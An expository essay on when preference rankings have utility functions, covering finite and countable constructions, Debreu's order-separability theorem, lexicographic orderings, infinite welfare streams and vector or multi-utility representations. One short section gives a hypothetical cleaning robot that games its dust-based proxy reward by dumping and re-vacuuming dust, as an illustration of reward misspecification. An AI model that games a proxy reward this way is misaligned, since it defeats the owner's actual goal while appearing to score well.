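# Ordinal utility representation theorems and the meaning of utility numbers

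## Preferences, rankings and numbers

A utility function represents a preference ranking with numbers, giving higher numbers to better alternatives. A utility representation theorem gives conditions under which a ranking has such a function. Economists have used the idea for most of a century, usually with the warning that the numbers represent only the order of the alternatives.

Suppose a person prefers a week in Kyoto to a week in Lisbon, and a week in Lisbon to a week of camping. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 11, 10 and 1, because both sets give higher numbers to the holidays she likes better. She was asked only to rank the holidays, so her answers don't show whether Lisbon is a huge improvement on camping and Kyoto only a small improvement on Lisbon, as the second set might suggest.

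### What counts as a ranking

The textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes a person's preferences as her answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of alternatives, she ticks one of three boxes: she prefers the first, she prefers the second, or she finds them equally desirable. She cannot answer "much better" or "slightly better", so the questionnaire doesn't record how strongly she prefers one alternative to another.

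An alternative x is *at least as good as* y for a person when she prefers x or finds the two equally desirable. This relation is a preference ordering if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two alternatives x and y, x is at least as good as y, y is at least as good as x, or both. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. If x and y are each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent between them, and they tie. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, she strictly prefers x.

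A utility function u for the ordering assigns a real number to every alternative so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Tied alternatives therefore get equal numbers, and a strictly preferred alternative gets a higher one.

If one utility function represents an ordering, so do infinitely many others. A strictly increasing transformation, such as doubling every number or multiplying by 3 and subtracting 7, keeps larger numbers larger and equal numbers equal. Applying one to a utility function therefore gives another that represents the same ordering. Squaring also preserves the order if no number is negative, but it turns −2 and 1 into 4 and 1, which reverses their order. Conversely, if u and w represent the same ordering, then a strictly increasing transformation turns each alternative's u value into its w value. The ordering thus determines the numbers only up to a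 strictly increasing transformation, which is what economists mean by ordinal utility.

A preference relation has a utility function only if it is complete and transitive. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so any relation that has a utility function inherits both properties.

Preferences most obviously fail to be transitive when they form a cycle, and sensible-looking procedures can produce cycles. Suppose a traveller judges holidays by price, food and scenery, and prefers whichever of two wins on most of the three. On price he ranks camping first, then Lisbon, then Kyoto. On food he ranks Lisbon, Kyoto, camping, and on scenery Kyoto, camping, Lisbon. Camping then beats Lisbon (price and scenery), Lisbon beats Kyoto (price and food), and Kyoto beats camping (food and scenery). A utility function would need u(camping)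 > u(Lisbon) > u(Kyoto) > u(camping), which would make u(camping) greater than itself. This is the Condorcet paradox, better known from voting, and Osborne and Rubinstein use it to show that a single person with several criteria can also have cyclic preferences.

If the traveller becomes more cautious and prefers one holiday to another only when all three criteria agree, his preferences no longer form a cycle, but they are also no longer complete. He now has no view on how camping compares with Lisbon. A single utility function cannot represent this, because the numbers it assigned to the two holidays would either rank one above the other or make them tied. Three separate functions, one per criterion, describe his attitude correctly if a preference is inferred only where all three agree, but this is weaker than a utility function in the sense used here.

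A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if their indifference is transitive. Someone who ignores price differences of up to €10 is indifferent between identical trips at €500 and €508, and between €508 and €516, yet prefers the trip at €500 to the one at €516. These preferences contain no cycle of strict preferences, but no utility function can represent them, because it would have to give all three trips the same number despite the preference for the €500 trip over the €516 one.

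Osborne and Rubinstein provide evidence on how often real people meet the two conditions. They report an online questionnaire with 36 questions, one for each pair of nine weekend packages that differed in city, hotel, food and price. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had answered, and only 15% of them gave fully transitive answers. The median respondent was inconsistent on 6 of the 84 triples, though not all 84 can be inconsistent together. Some of the inconsistency came from how the packages were described. Two of the nine were the same Paris weekend with its features listed in a different order, and a quarter of respondents were inconsistent across those two and a third, slightly different Paris weekend. Almost everyone called the two identical packages equally good, so that quarter were inconsistent because they compared the third package differently with each of the two.

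The questionnaire was long, and the paper calls it exhausting. The paper also observes that people tend to be embarrassed when someone points out an intransitivity, and change their answers. This suggests that many people accept transitivity as a standard even when their answers violate it. A representation theorem assumes a consistent ranking and doesn't show that a given person has one.

### Numbering a finite set

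When there are finitely many alternatives, a utility function can represent any complete and transitive preference relation. One such function sets u(x) equal to the number of alternatives strictly worse than x.

If x and y tie, then by transitivity the same alternatives are worse than each, so u(x) = u(y). If x is strictly better than y, then everything worse than y is also worse than x. So is y itself, which isn't counted in u(y), so u(x) is at least u(y) + 1. By completeness there are no other cases.

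Osborne and Rubinstein use a slightly different construction, in which they number the worst alternatives 1 and remove them, number the worst of the rest 2 and remove those, and continue until none are left. When there are ties, the two methods can give different numbers. Suppose a is best, b and c tie, and d is worst. Counting gives 3, 1, 1, 0, while removing the worst first gives 3, 2, 2, 1. The textbook's own example for this ordering uses 5, −1, −1, −17, which is as correct as the other two.

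### Numbering an endless list

Counting fails once infinitely many alternatives can lie below a single one. In an exercise from the same textbook, the alternatives are the positive whole numbers. Every even number is better than every odd number, and within each group larger numbers are better. All the odd numbers then lie below both 2 and 4, so the count is infinite for both and doesn't distinguish them. No utility function with whole-number values can represent this ranking, because the values of infinitely many odd numbers would have to fit between the values of 1 and 2.

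A set is countable if its members can be arranged in a list, possibly endless, in which each has a finite position. In the lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean proves that every preference ordering on a countable set has a utility function. The proof numbers the items one at a time, finding for each a number that fits with those already assigned. One rule that works uses fractions strictly between 0 and 1 and gives the first item 1/2. A new item that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. A new best item goes halfway between the previous best and 1, a new worst item halfway between the previous worst and 0, and any other item halfway between its nearest neighbours.

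On the odd-and-even ordering, taking the whole numbers in their usual sequence, the rule runs like this:

| Item | Where it falls among the earlier items | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first item | 1/2 |
| 2 | above 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | between 1 and 2 | 5/8 |
| 4 | above 2 | 7/8 |
| 5 | between 3 and 2 | 11/16 |
| 6 | above 4 | 15/16 |

The utilities of the odd numbers rise towards 3/4 without reaching it, and those of the even numbers rise from 3/4 towards 1. Only finitely many utilities are in use at any stage, and there is always another real number between two different ones, so there is always room for the next item without revising earlier utilities. Any two items have finite positions on the list, so by some finite stage both have utilities, and these are in the right order.

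Counting can also be adapted to infinite sets by using weights. Voorneveld and Weibull's *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist* (2016) starts from the idea that the better an alternative is, the larger the set of alternatives worse than it. The first item on the list gets weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so the weights sum to 1. The utility of x is the total weight of everything no better than x, including x itself. In the example, the odd numbers have a total weight of 2/3, so 2 gets 2/3 + 1/4 = 11/12 and 4 gets 11/12 + 1/16 = 47/48. These numbers differ from those in the table but represent the same ordering.

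Both methods require a list of the set's members. The real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be listed, because Cantor's diagonal argument shows that any list of them misses some. Such a set is called uncountable, and assigning numbers to its members one at a time leaves some without a number even after all the finite stages are complete.

One also cannot always number a new alternative after numbering an endless list. Suppose that, after all the whole numbers have been numbered as above, someone adds an alternative that is better than every odd number and worse than 2. Its number would have to be at least 3/4, because the odd numbers come arbitrarily close to 3/4, but also less than 3/4, because 2 already has that number. No number meets both conditions. Here one could start again with the new alternative at the head of the list, since the enlarged set is still countable. This is not possible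 with an uncountable set, because its members cannot all be put in a list.

This is a limit of the method, and an uncountable ordering may still have a utility function. If the alternatives are amounts of money and more is better, the amount can be used as the utility. Other uncountable orderings have no utility function. The standard example is a lexicographic ordering, which ranks the points of a square by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties.

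### From satisfaction to order

The economists who first put utility at the centre of their theory thought of it as a quantity of satisfaction. In the early 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras explained the value of a good by the utility of one more unit of it. Jevons wrote that utility as a mathematical function, though he admitted that nobody could measure it, as Moscati (2005) notes in *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971*. Textbooks now usually call the three cardinalists, meaning that their theory compared differences in utility. Moscati disputes this label in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, because they were looking for a unit of utility like a unit of length, which requires more than comparing differences. According to Mornati (2020), in *Vilfredo Pareto*, Pareto wrote a paper for a student association in Lausanne in December 1898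 on how to get round the impossibility of measuring utility, and by 1900 he was describing a person's tastes as a book. Each page lists combinations of goods between which the person is indifferent, and the pages run in order of preference. The page number is then a utility number, and any other numbering that rises from page to page would do as well. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, started from this idea to rebuild the theory of demand, which they thought Pareto had left unfinished. They wrote that successive positions might carry the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and that no behaviour of the individual could favour one series over the other. They credited Irving Fisher with observing earlier that market equilibrium depends only on which exchanges leave people indifferent. Osborne and Rubinstein trace the formal definition of a preference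 relation to Ragnar Frisch in 1926, and the first formal analysis of when such a relation has a utility function to Herman Wold in 1943.

### Policies, rewards and proxies

Hicks and Allen could discard everything about utility numbers except their order because their consumer chooses among complete bundles of goods, which requires only a ranking. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high numerical score, uses numbers differently.

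A cleaning robot's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, possibly at random. For example, it might vacuum the hall when nobody is there, return to the charger when its battery is low, and choose between the kitchen and the bathroom by a coin toss. Its reward function is the set of numbers whose expected total it is trained to maximise, where "expected" means averaged over chance outcomes. The owner wants a clean flat, and a reward function that expressed exactly that would be the true reward. But cleanliness is hard to measure, so the manufacturer rewards the robot for each gram of dust it picks up. This is a proxy reward, the one the robot is actually trained to maximise. More dust in the bag usually means less on the floor, but the robot can also collect a lot of dust by emptying its bag onto the carpet and vacuuming it up again.

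That proxy ranks some results in the wrong order, but a proxy can also mislead when it ranks every result correctly. Suppose each day ends with the flat dirty, tidy or spotless, and that the true reward for these is 1, 10 and 11 while the proxy gives 1, 2 and 3, the same two sets of numbers as for the holidays. One policy leaves the flat tidy every day. Another leaves it spotless on three days in five and dirty on the other two. By the true reward, the first policy averages 10 and the second 7. By the proxy, the first averages 2 and the second 2.2. The two reward functions rank the days in the same order but the policies in opposite orders, because an average depends on the gaps between the numbers, which the ranking of days doesn't determine. A proxy that ranked whole policies in the same order as the true reward would have picked the same one.

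We can ask when utility numbers can represent a ranking and which claims made with them are meaningful. We can also ask when one set of numbers can replace another, so that whatever scores highest on the proxy also scores highest on the true reward.

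## The exact condition for a utility function to exist

Amounts of money have a utility function, even though there are uncountably many of them, because a countable set of amounts, the rational numbers of euros, has a member between any two different amounts. A ranking has a utility function exactly when it has a countable set of roughly this kind.

A set Z of alternatives is order-dense if, whenever x is strictly better than y, some member of Z lies strictly between them or ties with one of them. A preference ordering is order-separable if it has an order-dense set that is finite or countably infinite. The theorem is that a preference ordering has a utility function if and only if it is order-separable.

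### Three names and three versions

Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971) trace the theorem's history in *Construction of Numerical Functions*, a chapter of their textbook on measurement. In 1895 Georg Cantor proved the countable case, by assigning numbers to the items one at a time, and also proved a result almost as strong as the full theorem. Garrett Birkhoff seems to have been the first to state the full theorem, in 1948, but the proof he sketched is incomplete. In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that order-separability is sufficient, in a lemma leading to his results about continuity. Readers at the time mainly noticed the continuity results. In *Decision Processes*, a review of the volume that contained Debreu's article, Suppes (1955) credited the article with giving sufficient topological conditions for a numerical representation.

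The density condition has three versions. Cantor's requires a member of Z strictly between x and y whenever x is above y. The whole numbers, ranked by size, fail this test because no whole number lies between 3 and 4, yet each number can be its own utility. Cantor's version is therefore not necessary for a utility function to exist, though it is sufficient.

Birkhoff's version requires a member of Z strictly between x and y only when neither x nor y is in Z. The whole numbers now satisfy the condition, since Z can contain all of them. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, uses this version and bases his proof on Birkhoff's outline. Debreu's version is the one defined above, and *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) calls it Debreu separability.

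The last two versions are equivalent when there are no ties, because a z that is no better than x, no worse than y and different from both must lie strictly between them. They can differ when there are ties. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, and those above 1/2 all tie and are better than the rest, which also tie with each other. Utilities of 1 and 0 represent this ranking. But any countable Z omits some members of each group, and nothing lies strictly between an omitted member of one group and an omitted member of the other, so Birkhoff's version fails. Fishburn avoids the problem by treating each group of tied alternatives as a single item. This is unnecessary with Debreu's version, because Z needs only one member of either group.

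### From a countable set to a utility function

Suppose a ranking has a countable order-dense set. List its members as z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and give zₙ the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so that the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... Then define

u(x) = (total weight of the z's below x) − (total weight of the z's above x).

A z that ties with x contributes nothing. The weights add up to at most 1, so u(x) always lies between −1 and 1.

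Suppose first that x is at least as good as y. By transitivity, every z below y is also below x, so the first total is at least as large for x as for y. Every z above x is also above y, so the second total is no larger for x than for y. Hence u(x) ≥ u(y). If x and y tie, the same argument with x and y swapped gives u(y) ≥ u(x), so u(x) = u(y).

If x is above y, the inequality has to be strict. By order-density, some member z_k is no better than x and no worse than y. It cannot tie with both, or x and y would tie with each other. If z_k is below x, its weight counts in favour of x but not in favour of y, because z_k is not below y. If z_k is above y, its weight counts against y but not against x. In either case u(x) exceeds u(y) by at least 2⁻ᵏ. By completeness there are no other cases, so u represents the ranking.

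The ranking of Kyoto above Lisbon above camping needs only one z, Lisbon. It lies between Kyoto and camping, and it also covers the two pairs it belongs to. With Lisbon as z₁, Kyoto gets 1/2, Lisbon 0 and camping −1/2. If the formula used only the first total, Lisbon and camping would both get 0.

Now add Porto, which ties with Lisbon, and a week at home, which is worse than camping. Lisbon and camping together form an order-dense set, and we can list them in either order:

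| Holiday | Lisbon listed first | Camping listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Lisbon, Porto | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Camping | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| Home | −3/4 | −3/4 |

In the first column, the step from Lisbon to Kyoto is twice as large as the step from home to camping, and in the second it is half as large. The step sizes come from the order of the list, not from the holidays.

The formula works in the same way when there are uncountably many alternatives. Suppose the alternatives are all bundles of x kilos of apples and y kilos of pears, and a person ranks bundles only by their total weight, x + y. The bundles in which both amounts are rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) form a countable set. This set is also order-dense, because if one bundle weighs more than another, some rational number q lies strictly between their totals, and the bundle of q kilos of apples and no pears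 ranks strictly between them.

Take bundle A, with √2 kilos of apples and 1 of pears (about 2.414 in total), and bundle B, with 2 kilos of apples and 0.4 of pears (2.4 in total). Suppose the list of rational bundles starts like this:

| Rational bundle | Total | Contribution to u(A) | Contribution to u(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| (1/2, 0) | 0.5 | +1/8 | +1/8 |
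| (2, 1/2) | 2.5 | −1/16 | −1/16 |
| (2.41, 0) | 2.41 | +1/32 | −1/32 |

The first four bundles don't distinguish A from B, but the fifth lies between them. After the fifth, A's total is 11/32 and B's is 9/32. Later bundles can widen this gap but cannot narrow it, because any z below B is also below A, and any z above A is also above B.

For this ranking, x + y is a much simpler and better-behaved utility function than the constructed one, which jumps at a total of 2 kilos. The bundle (1, 1) counts against anything slightly lighter than 2 kilos, contributes nothing at exactly 2, and counts in favour of anything heavier. The utility therefore rises by at least 1/2 at 2 kilos and by at least another 1/2 just above it. The function makes smaller jumps at all other rational totals, because each is the total of some rational bundle.

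*Construction of Numerical Functions* proves the result differently. It starts with a countable order-dense set and adds both ends of every gap, where a gap is a pair of alternatives, one above the other, with nothing in between. It then numbers the enlarged set by Cantor's method and gives every other alternative the smallest number that is at least as large as the numbers of all the members below it. Without the enlargement, an alternative x outside the set would get the same number as a member y whenever x was above y with nothing in between.

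Krantz and his co-authors are not very satisfied with this definition. To find the number of an alternative outside the countable set, one must first number the whole set, which may take infinitely many steps, and stopping early doesn't give a useful approximation. With the 2⁻ⁿ formula, comparing x with the first N members of the list does fix u(x) to within 2⁻ᴺ, but that closeness has no meaning in terms of the ranking, because a strictly increasing transformation can stretch a small difference into a large one.

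### From a utility function to a countable set

For the other direction, suppose a ranking has a utility function u. We need to find a countable order-dense set, and we can build most of it using the rational numbers. For every pair of rational numbers r < r′, we pick one alternative whose utility is strictly between them, if there is one. There are countably many such pairs, so the alternatives we pick form a countable set.

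This set may not be enough. Suppose the utilities in use are all the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. An alternative with utility 2 ranks above one with utility 1, and no alternative lies between them. But every rational interval that contains 1 or 2 also contains other utilities, so the picks may include no alternative with a utility of exactly 1 or 2. In that case, they don't cover this pair.

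Adding one alternative from each end of every gap solves this, but the set stays countable only if there are countably many gaps. Each gap leaves an open interval of unused numbers between two utilities. These intervals don't overlap, and each contains a rational number, so we can match each gap with a different rational number. The rational numbers are countable, so there are only countably many gaps.

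The enlarged set is order-dense. Let x be above y. If nothing lies between them, they form a gap, and the set contains an alternative that ties with x. Otherwise some w lies between them. Some rational number r lies between u(y) and u(w), and another, r′, lies between u(w) and u(x). Because u(w) is between r and r′, we picked an alternative for this pair. Its utility is also between r and r′, so it ranks above y and below x.

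The last step infers a ranking from a comparison of utilities, so it depends on completeness. Fishburn gives an example without completeness. Let the alternatives be the real numbers, and let y be better than x exactly when y exceeds x by a positive whole number, so that 3.3 is better than 2.3 but 3 is not comparable with either. The function u(x) = x gives better alternatives higher numbers, but no countable set is order-dense. Nothing lies between x and x + 1 in this ranking, so an order-dense set must contain at least one number from every such pair, and uncountably many of these pairs don't overlap.

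Economists call this weaker kind of function a Richter-Peleg representation. It gives the better of two alternatives a higher number, but it can also give one a higher number when neither is better. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) gives an exact condition for such a function to exist, which reduces to Debreu's when preferences are complete but differs from it otherwise. Order-separability is still sufficient without completeness, because the 2⁻ⁿ argument for x above y used only transitivity and the order-dense set.

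### Room on the number line

The real line has uncountably many points, but it cannot contain uncountably many disjoint intervals of positive length, because each would contain a different rational number and the rationals are countable. A ranking therefore has no utility function if it contains uncountably many steps that each require a separate interval. This is why the lexicographic ordering of a square has no utility function, even though a square has no more points than a line.

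Isidore Fleischer found an equivalent condition that separates two ways a ranking can fail to fit into the real numbers. According to *On a theorem of Fleischer*, a ranking without ties fits if and only if it has countably many gaps and is separable in its order topology. Separability means, roughly, that some countable set has a member in every nonempty stretch of the ranking.

Fishburn warns that the order-density condition has no "simple, intuitive interpretation". That seems too pessimistic about the number line, where the condition just limits how many separate steps a ranking can have. The warning is fair, though, if one wants a reason why a person's preferences should satisfy the condition. Someone with cyclic preferences can usually see that something is wrong, but it is hard to say what mistake a person makes by having preferences that violate order density.

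### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine a unique utility function, since applying a strictly increasing transformation to one gives another. Some of these transformations work only on the values the utility function takes. If all the utilities are negative, for example, replacing each u by −1/u preserves their order. But −1/u grows without limit as u approaches 0, so the transformation can't be extended to 0 and remain strictly increasing.

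The theorem does not guarantee that similar bundles get similar numbers either, as the jumps in the apples-and-pears example show. According to *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* (Varma, 1989), order-separability is also enough for some utility function to be continuous in the order topology, where the ranking determines which alternatives are close. Continuity in the ordinary sense, where bundles are close if their quantities are close, requires a further condition on preferences.

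Finite choice data cannot test order-separability. Fishburn (1968), in *Utility Theory*, distinguishes assumptions about preferences alone, such as transitivity, from those that also require certain alternatives to exist. Order-separability is of the second kind because it requires a suitable countable set of alternatives. Three answers can refute transitivity, and most respondents to the weekend questionnaire that Osborne and Rubinstein report did violate it. But a finite set of consistent answers ranks only finitely many alternatives, and such a ranking always has a utility function. For example, over any finite set of points in a square, a person with lexicographic preferences gives the same answers as someone who ranks points by multiplying the first coordinate by a large enough number and adding the second. Their answers match even though only the second person has a utility function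 for the whole square.

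## Rankings that no real-valued function represents

A lexicographic ordering ranks alternatives by their first coordinate and uses each later coordinate only to break ties in the earlier ones, as a dictionary orders words by their letters. Suppose a patient judges treatments by two numbers between 0 and 1, the chance of survival and the comfort of the recovery. She prefers the treatment with the better chance of survival, however small the difference, and considers comfort only when the chances are exactly equal. For her, (x₁, x₂) is at least as good as (y₁, y₂) if x₁ > y₁, or if x₁ = y₁ and x₂ ≥ y₂.

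This ordering is complete and transitive, but it has no utility function. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* gives a short proof for the square.

Suppose a utility function u represented this ranking. For each survival chance t, the treatment (t, 1) is strictly better than (t, 0), so the interval from u(t, 0) to u(t, 1) has positive length. If t′ is a better chance than t, then (t′, 0) is better than (t, 1), so the interval for t′ lies entirely above the interval for t. The intervals therefore don't overlap, and each contains a rational number that no other interval contains. But there are uncountably many intervals, one for each t between 0 and 1, and only countably many rational numbers, so u cannot exist.

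The proof doesn't assume that u is continuous, so it rules out discontinuous utility functions too. It also uses only two levels of comfort, so the patient's ranking would still have no utility function if every recovery were either comfortable or uncomfortable.

### How much weight the first coordinate needs

If both numbers come from a finite grid, a weighted sum can represent the ranking. Let u = Kx₁ + x₂, where K is the weight on survival. On a grid of tenths, the smallest improvement in survival is 1/10 and the largest loss of comfort is 1, so K must be greater than 10. With K = 5, the treatment (0.4, 0) gets 2 and (0.3, 1) gets 2.5, which is the wrong order. With K = 11, they get 4.4 and 4.3, which is the right order. A finer grid requires a larger K, as the table shows.

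| Grid step | K must exceed | A close comparison | Utilities with K one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | (0.4, 0) and (0.3, 1) | 4.4 and 4.3 |
| 1/100 | 100 | (0.31, 0) and (0.30, 1) | 31.31 and 31.30 |
| 1/1000 | 1,000 | (0.301, 0) and (0.300, 1) | 301.301 and 301.300 |

No weight is large enough for the whole square, because for any weight K there are two survival chances that differ by less than 1/K. No weight is large enough for the points with rational coordinates either, but there are only countably many of them, so some other utility function does represent their ranking.

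We can construct one by listing the rational survival chances as q₁, q₂, q₃, ... and reserving an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ for the treatments with chance qₙ. The utility of a treatment with chance qₖ and comfort c is the total length reserved for all lower chances, plus 2⁻ᵏc. The reserved lengths add up to 1, so all the intervals fit between 0 and 1. Comfort doesn't have to be rational, because each interval has room for every comfort level from 0 to 1.

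*The representability number of a chain* (Giarlotta, 2005) gives the general rule. For finitely many criteria, each with at least two levels, a lexicographic ordering of all their combinations has a utility function exactly when every criterion before the last has countably many levels and the last has a utility function of its own. The order of the criteria therefore matters. Ranking hotels first by number of stars and then by exact distance from the sea can be represented by a utility function, but the ranking with those criteria reversed cannot if every distance is possible.

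A real-valued function can represent a lexicographic ranking even with an infinite list of criteria, if each criterion has only countably many levels. For yes-or-no criteria, one such function is the sum of the terms xₙ/3ⁿ, where xₙ is 1 if the alternative meets criterion n and 0 if not. Meeting criterion n adds 1/3ⁿ, while all the later criteria together can add only half as much.

### Other rankings without a utility function

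In *The non-existence of a utility function* (2002), Beardon, Candeal, Herden, Induráin and Mehta classified all complete and transitive rankings that have no utility function. They treated tied alternatives as one item and found four kinds, which they called long, planar, Aronszajn-like and Souslin.

A planar ranking contains a copy of some part of the lexicographic plane, one that has no utility function. The patient's treatments with two comfort levels are one example. *Semicontinuous Planar Total Preorders on Non-Separable Metric Spaces* (Campión, Candeal and Induráin, 2009) uses another, a comb made of points along a line with an upright tooth of fixed height at each of uncountably many of them. A utility function would have to give each tooth its own interval of utilities, just as it would for each survival chance.

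A long ranking contains an ascending or descending sequence with uncountably many steps. Suppose a company has job grades 0, 1, 2 and so on, then a grade above all of these, then another above that. Every grade has a next one, and any countable collection of grades has a grade above it. There are uncountably many grades, but each has only countably many below it. Mathematicians call this ordering the first uncountable ordinal. It has no utility function, because each step from one grade to the next would need its own interval of real numbers, and the real line has room for only countably many non-overlapping intervals.

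An Aronszajn ranking has uncountably many members and is not long, but no uncountable part of it has a utility function. In the lexicographic square, by contrast, the treatments with comfort 0 form an uncountable part, and their survival chances can serve as utilities. One can construct an Aronszajn ranking by ordering the nodes of a branching tree as a dictionary orders words. The tree has uncountably many levels, only countably many nodes on each level, and no path that continues through all the levels.

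In a Souslin ranking, any collection of non-overlapping intervals is countable, where an interval is everything strictly between two alternatives. The argument used for the square therefore doesn't rule out a utility function. But Fleischer's condition requires a countable set with a member in every nonempty interval, and a Souslin ranking has no such set, so it has no utility function. Giarlotta notes that the usual axioms of set theory don't settle whether Souslin rankings exist. Giarlotta and Campión et al. both state the classification with only three kinds (long, planar and Aronszajn), so a Souslin ranking doesn't need its own category.

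### Infinite streams of wellbeing

The Aronszajn and Souslin examples are unlikely to describe anyone's preferences, but a similar failure occurs in a question that economists and philosophers care about, which is how to compare possible futures with no last generation. Each future is a stream, an endless list giving each generation's wellbeing as a number from 0 to 1.

Two natural requirements for a function W that evaluates streams are strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Strong Pareto requires that a stream get a higher number than another if it is at least as good for every generation and better for at least one. Finite anonymity requires that exchanging the wellbeing levels of finitely many generations leave the number unchanged. Total wellbeing would satisfy both if there were finitely many generations, but with infinitely many, the total can be infinite. We can make it finite by giving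 the generations weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but then exchanging the levels of the first two generations can change the result.

Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function satisfies both requirements. Their result holds even if every generation's wellbeing is either 0 or 1, and the proof again works by constructing uncountably many intervals that don't overlap.

Let r₁, r₂, r₃, ... be a list of the rational numbers between 0 and 1. For each real number t between 0 and 1, let a(t) be the stream in which generation n has wellbeing 1 if rₙ < t and 0 otherwise. Let b(t) be the same stream, except that one generation with wellbeing 0 is raised to 1. By strong Pareto, W(b(t)) is greater than W(a(t)), so an interval lies between them.

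If t′ is greater than t, infinitely many rationals lie between them, so a(t′) gives 1 to infinitely many generations that have 0 in a(t). The stream b(t) raises only one generation. If that generation also has 1 in a(t′), then a(t′) is better than b(t) by strong Pareto. If it doesn't, we can swap its level in b(t) with that of a generation that has 1 in a(t′) and 0 in b(t). By anonymity the swap doesn't change W, and strong Pareto ranks a(t′) above the rearranged stream. Either way, W(a(t′)) is greater than W(b(t)), so the interval for t′ lies above the interval for t. Each t would therefore have a separate interval, which is impossible.

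Although the theorem rules out a real-valued function that satisfies both requirements, complete rankings of streams can still satisfy them. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* reports that Svensson proved this in 1980. His proof uses a theorem to extend an incomplete ranking to a complete one, and it establishes that such a ranking exists without giving a way to find one. Someone who accepts both requirements can therefore rank all possible futures consistently, but cannot represent that ranking by assigning a real number to each future.

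### Vectors and infinitesimals

One solution is to use several numbers instead of one. For the patient, the list (survival, comfort) works if we compare survival first and use comfort to break ties. The economist John Chipman argued in 1960 that such lists are the general form of utility. According to Suppes, Thrall had already discussed their use in game theory in the volume that contained Debreu's article. Thrall's player maximises the first component, then uses the second to choose among alternatives that tie on the first.

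Giarlotta measures how long the list must be. The patient's ranking needs two components, and the lexicographic ordering of all points with n real coordinates needs n. The job grades and the Aronszajn and Souslin rankings need an uncountable sequence of components, so even an infinite list indexed by 1, 2, 3, ... is too short. Vectors also lack the single scale that methods for maximising one function require.

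Another repair still assigns one number to each alternative, but draws the numbers from a system larger than the reals. Dividing Kx₁ + x₂ by K gives x₁ + x₂/K, which represents the same ranking. For this to work on the whole square, 1/K would have to be positive but smaller than every positive real number. Some extensions of the reals contain such numbers, called infinitesimals. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, shows that if ε is one of them, x₁ + εx₂ represents the lexicographic plane. Any nonzero real-valued difference in survival then outweighs ε times any real-valued difference in comfort. There are uncountably many choices of ε, and the preferences don't determine which one to use. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove a related result for coherent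 preferences over gambles.

### One-way functions

If a person cannot compare some alternatives, a Richter-Peleg function may be enough, since it only has to respect her ties and strict preferences. When preferences are complete, a Richter-Peleg function is a utility function, so it doesn't help with the lexicographic square. It doesn't help with streams either, because a Richter-Peleg function for the incomplete ranking that follows from strong Pareto and finite anonymity would have to satisfy both requirements, and no real-valued function does.

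*Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* shows that such a function exists exactly when preferences meet two conditions. The first is that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. The traveller who ignores price differences of up to €10 violates this condition, because a chain of indifferences links the €516 trip to the €500 trip that he strictly prefers.

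The second condition applies after adding every comparison that transitivity implies. It generalises order-separability by replacing the single alternatives in an order-dense set with countably many groups of alternatives. No member of a group may be strictly better than another, and the groups must separate every strict preference. Sometimes suitable groups exist only after one adds imaginary alternatives. Given a Richter-Peleg function u, the paper adds a "shadow" of each alternative x for every rational number q below u(x). The shadow is worse than x and has utility q. Shadows with the same q form a group, so there are only countably many groups.

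Any alternative that maximises a Richter-Peleg function is undominated, meaning that nothing available is strictly better, but some undominated alternatives may not maximise the function. Suppose a traveller prefers a good hotel in Lisbon to a bad one, and can't compare either with Kyoto. If he chooses between Kyoto and the good hotel, both are undominated, but both maximise the function only if it gives them equal numbers. The same is true of Kyoto and the bad hotel. No single function can meet both conditions, because the two hotels would then get the same number, and a Richter-Peleg function must give the good hotel a higher one. The paper proves that for any given menu some Richter-Peleg function has exactly the undominated alternatives as its maximisers, but a different menu may need a different function.

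The numbers also don't show which alternatives the traveller can compare. If Kyoto and the good hotel both get 5, he might be indifferent between them or unable to compare them.

### Families of functions

A multi-utility representation avoids this loss by using a family of functions. One alternative is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the family gives it at least as high a number. If two functions rank a pair of alternatives in opposite orders, the person can't compare them.

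The cautious traveller's three functions, one each for price, food and scenery, are such a family. Two functions are enough, though, because his criteria disagree about every pair of holidays. One function gives Kyoto, Lisbon and camping 3, 2 and 1, and the other gives them 1, 2 and 3. The functions in the family therefore needn't correspond to the criteria behind his preferences. According to *A new approach on distributed systems* (2023), if every function must also be a Richter-Peleg function, the number needed equals the dimension of the ordering. The dimension is the smallest number of complete rankings without ties that agree on exactly the comparisons in the ordering.

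The lexicographic square also has a multi-utility representation, though not a very useful one. Each treatment z has a function that gives 1 to every treatment at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. Together these functions reproduce the ranking, but there are as many functions as treatments. A countable family can't work, because rescaling its functions to lie between 0 and 1 and adding them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would give a single utility function for the square. The same argument rules out a countable family for the incomplete ranking of streams, because the weighted sum would be a Richter-Peleg function.

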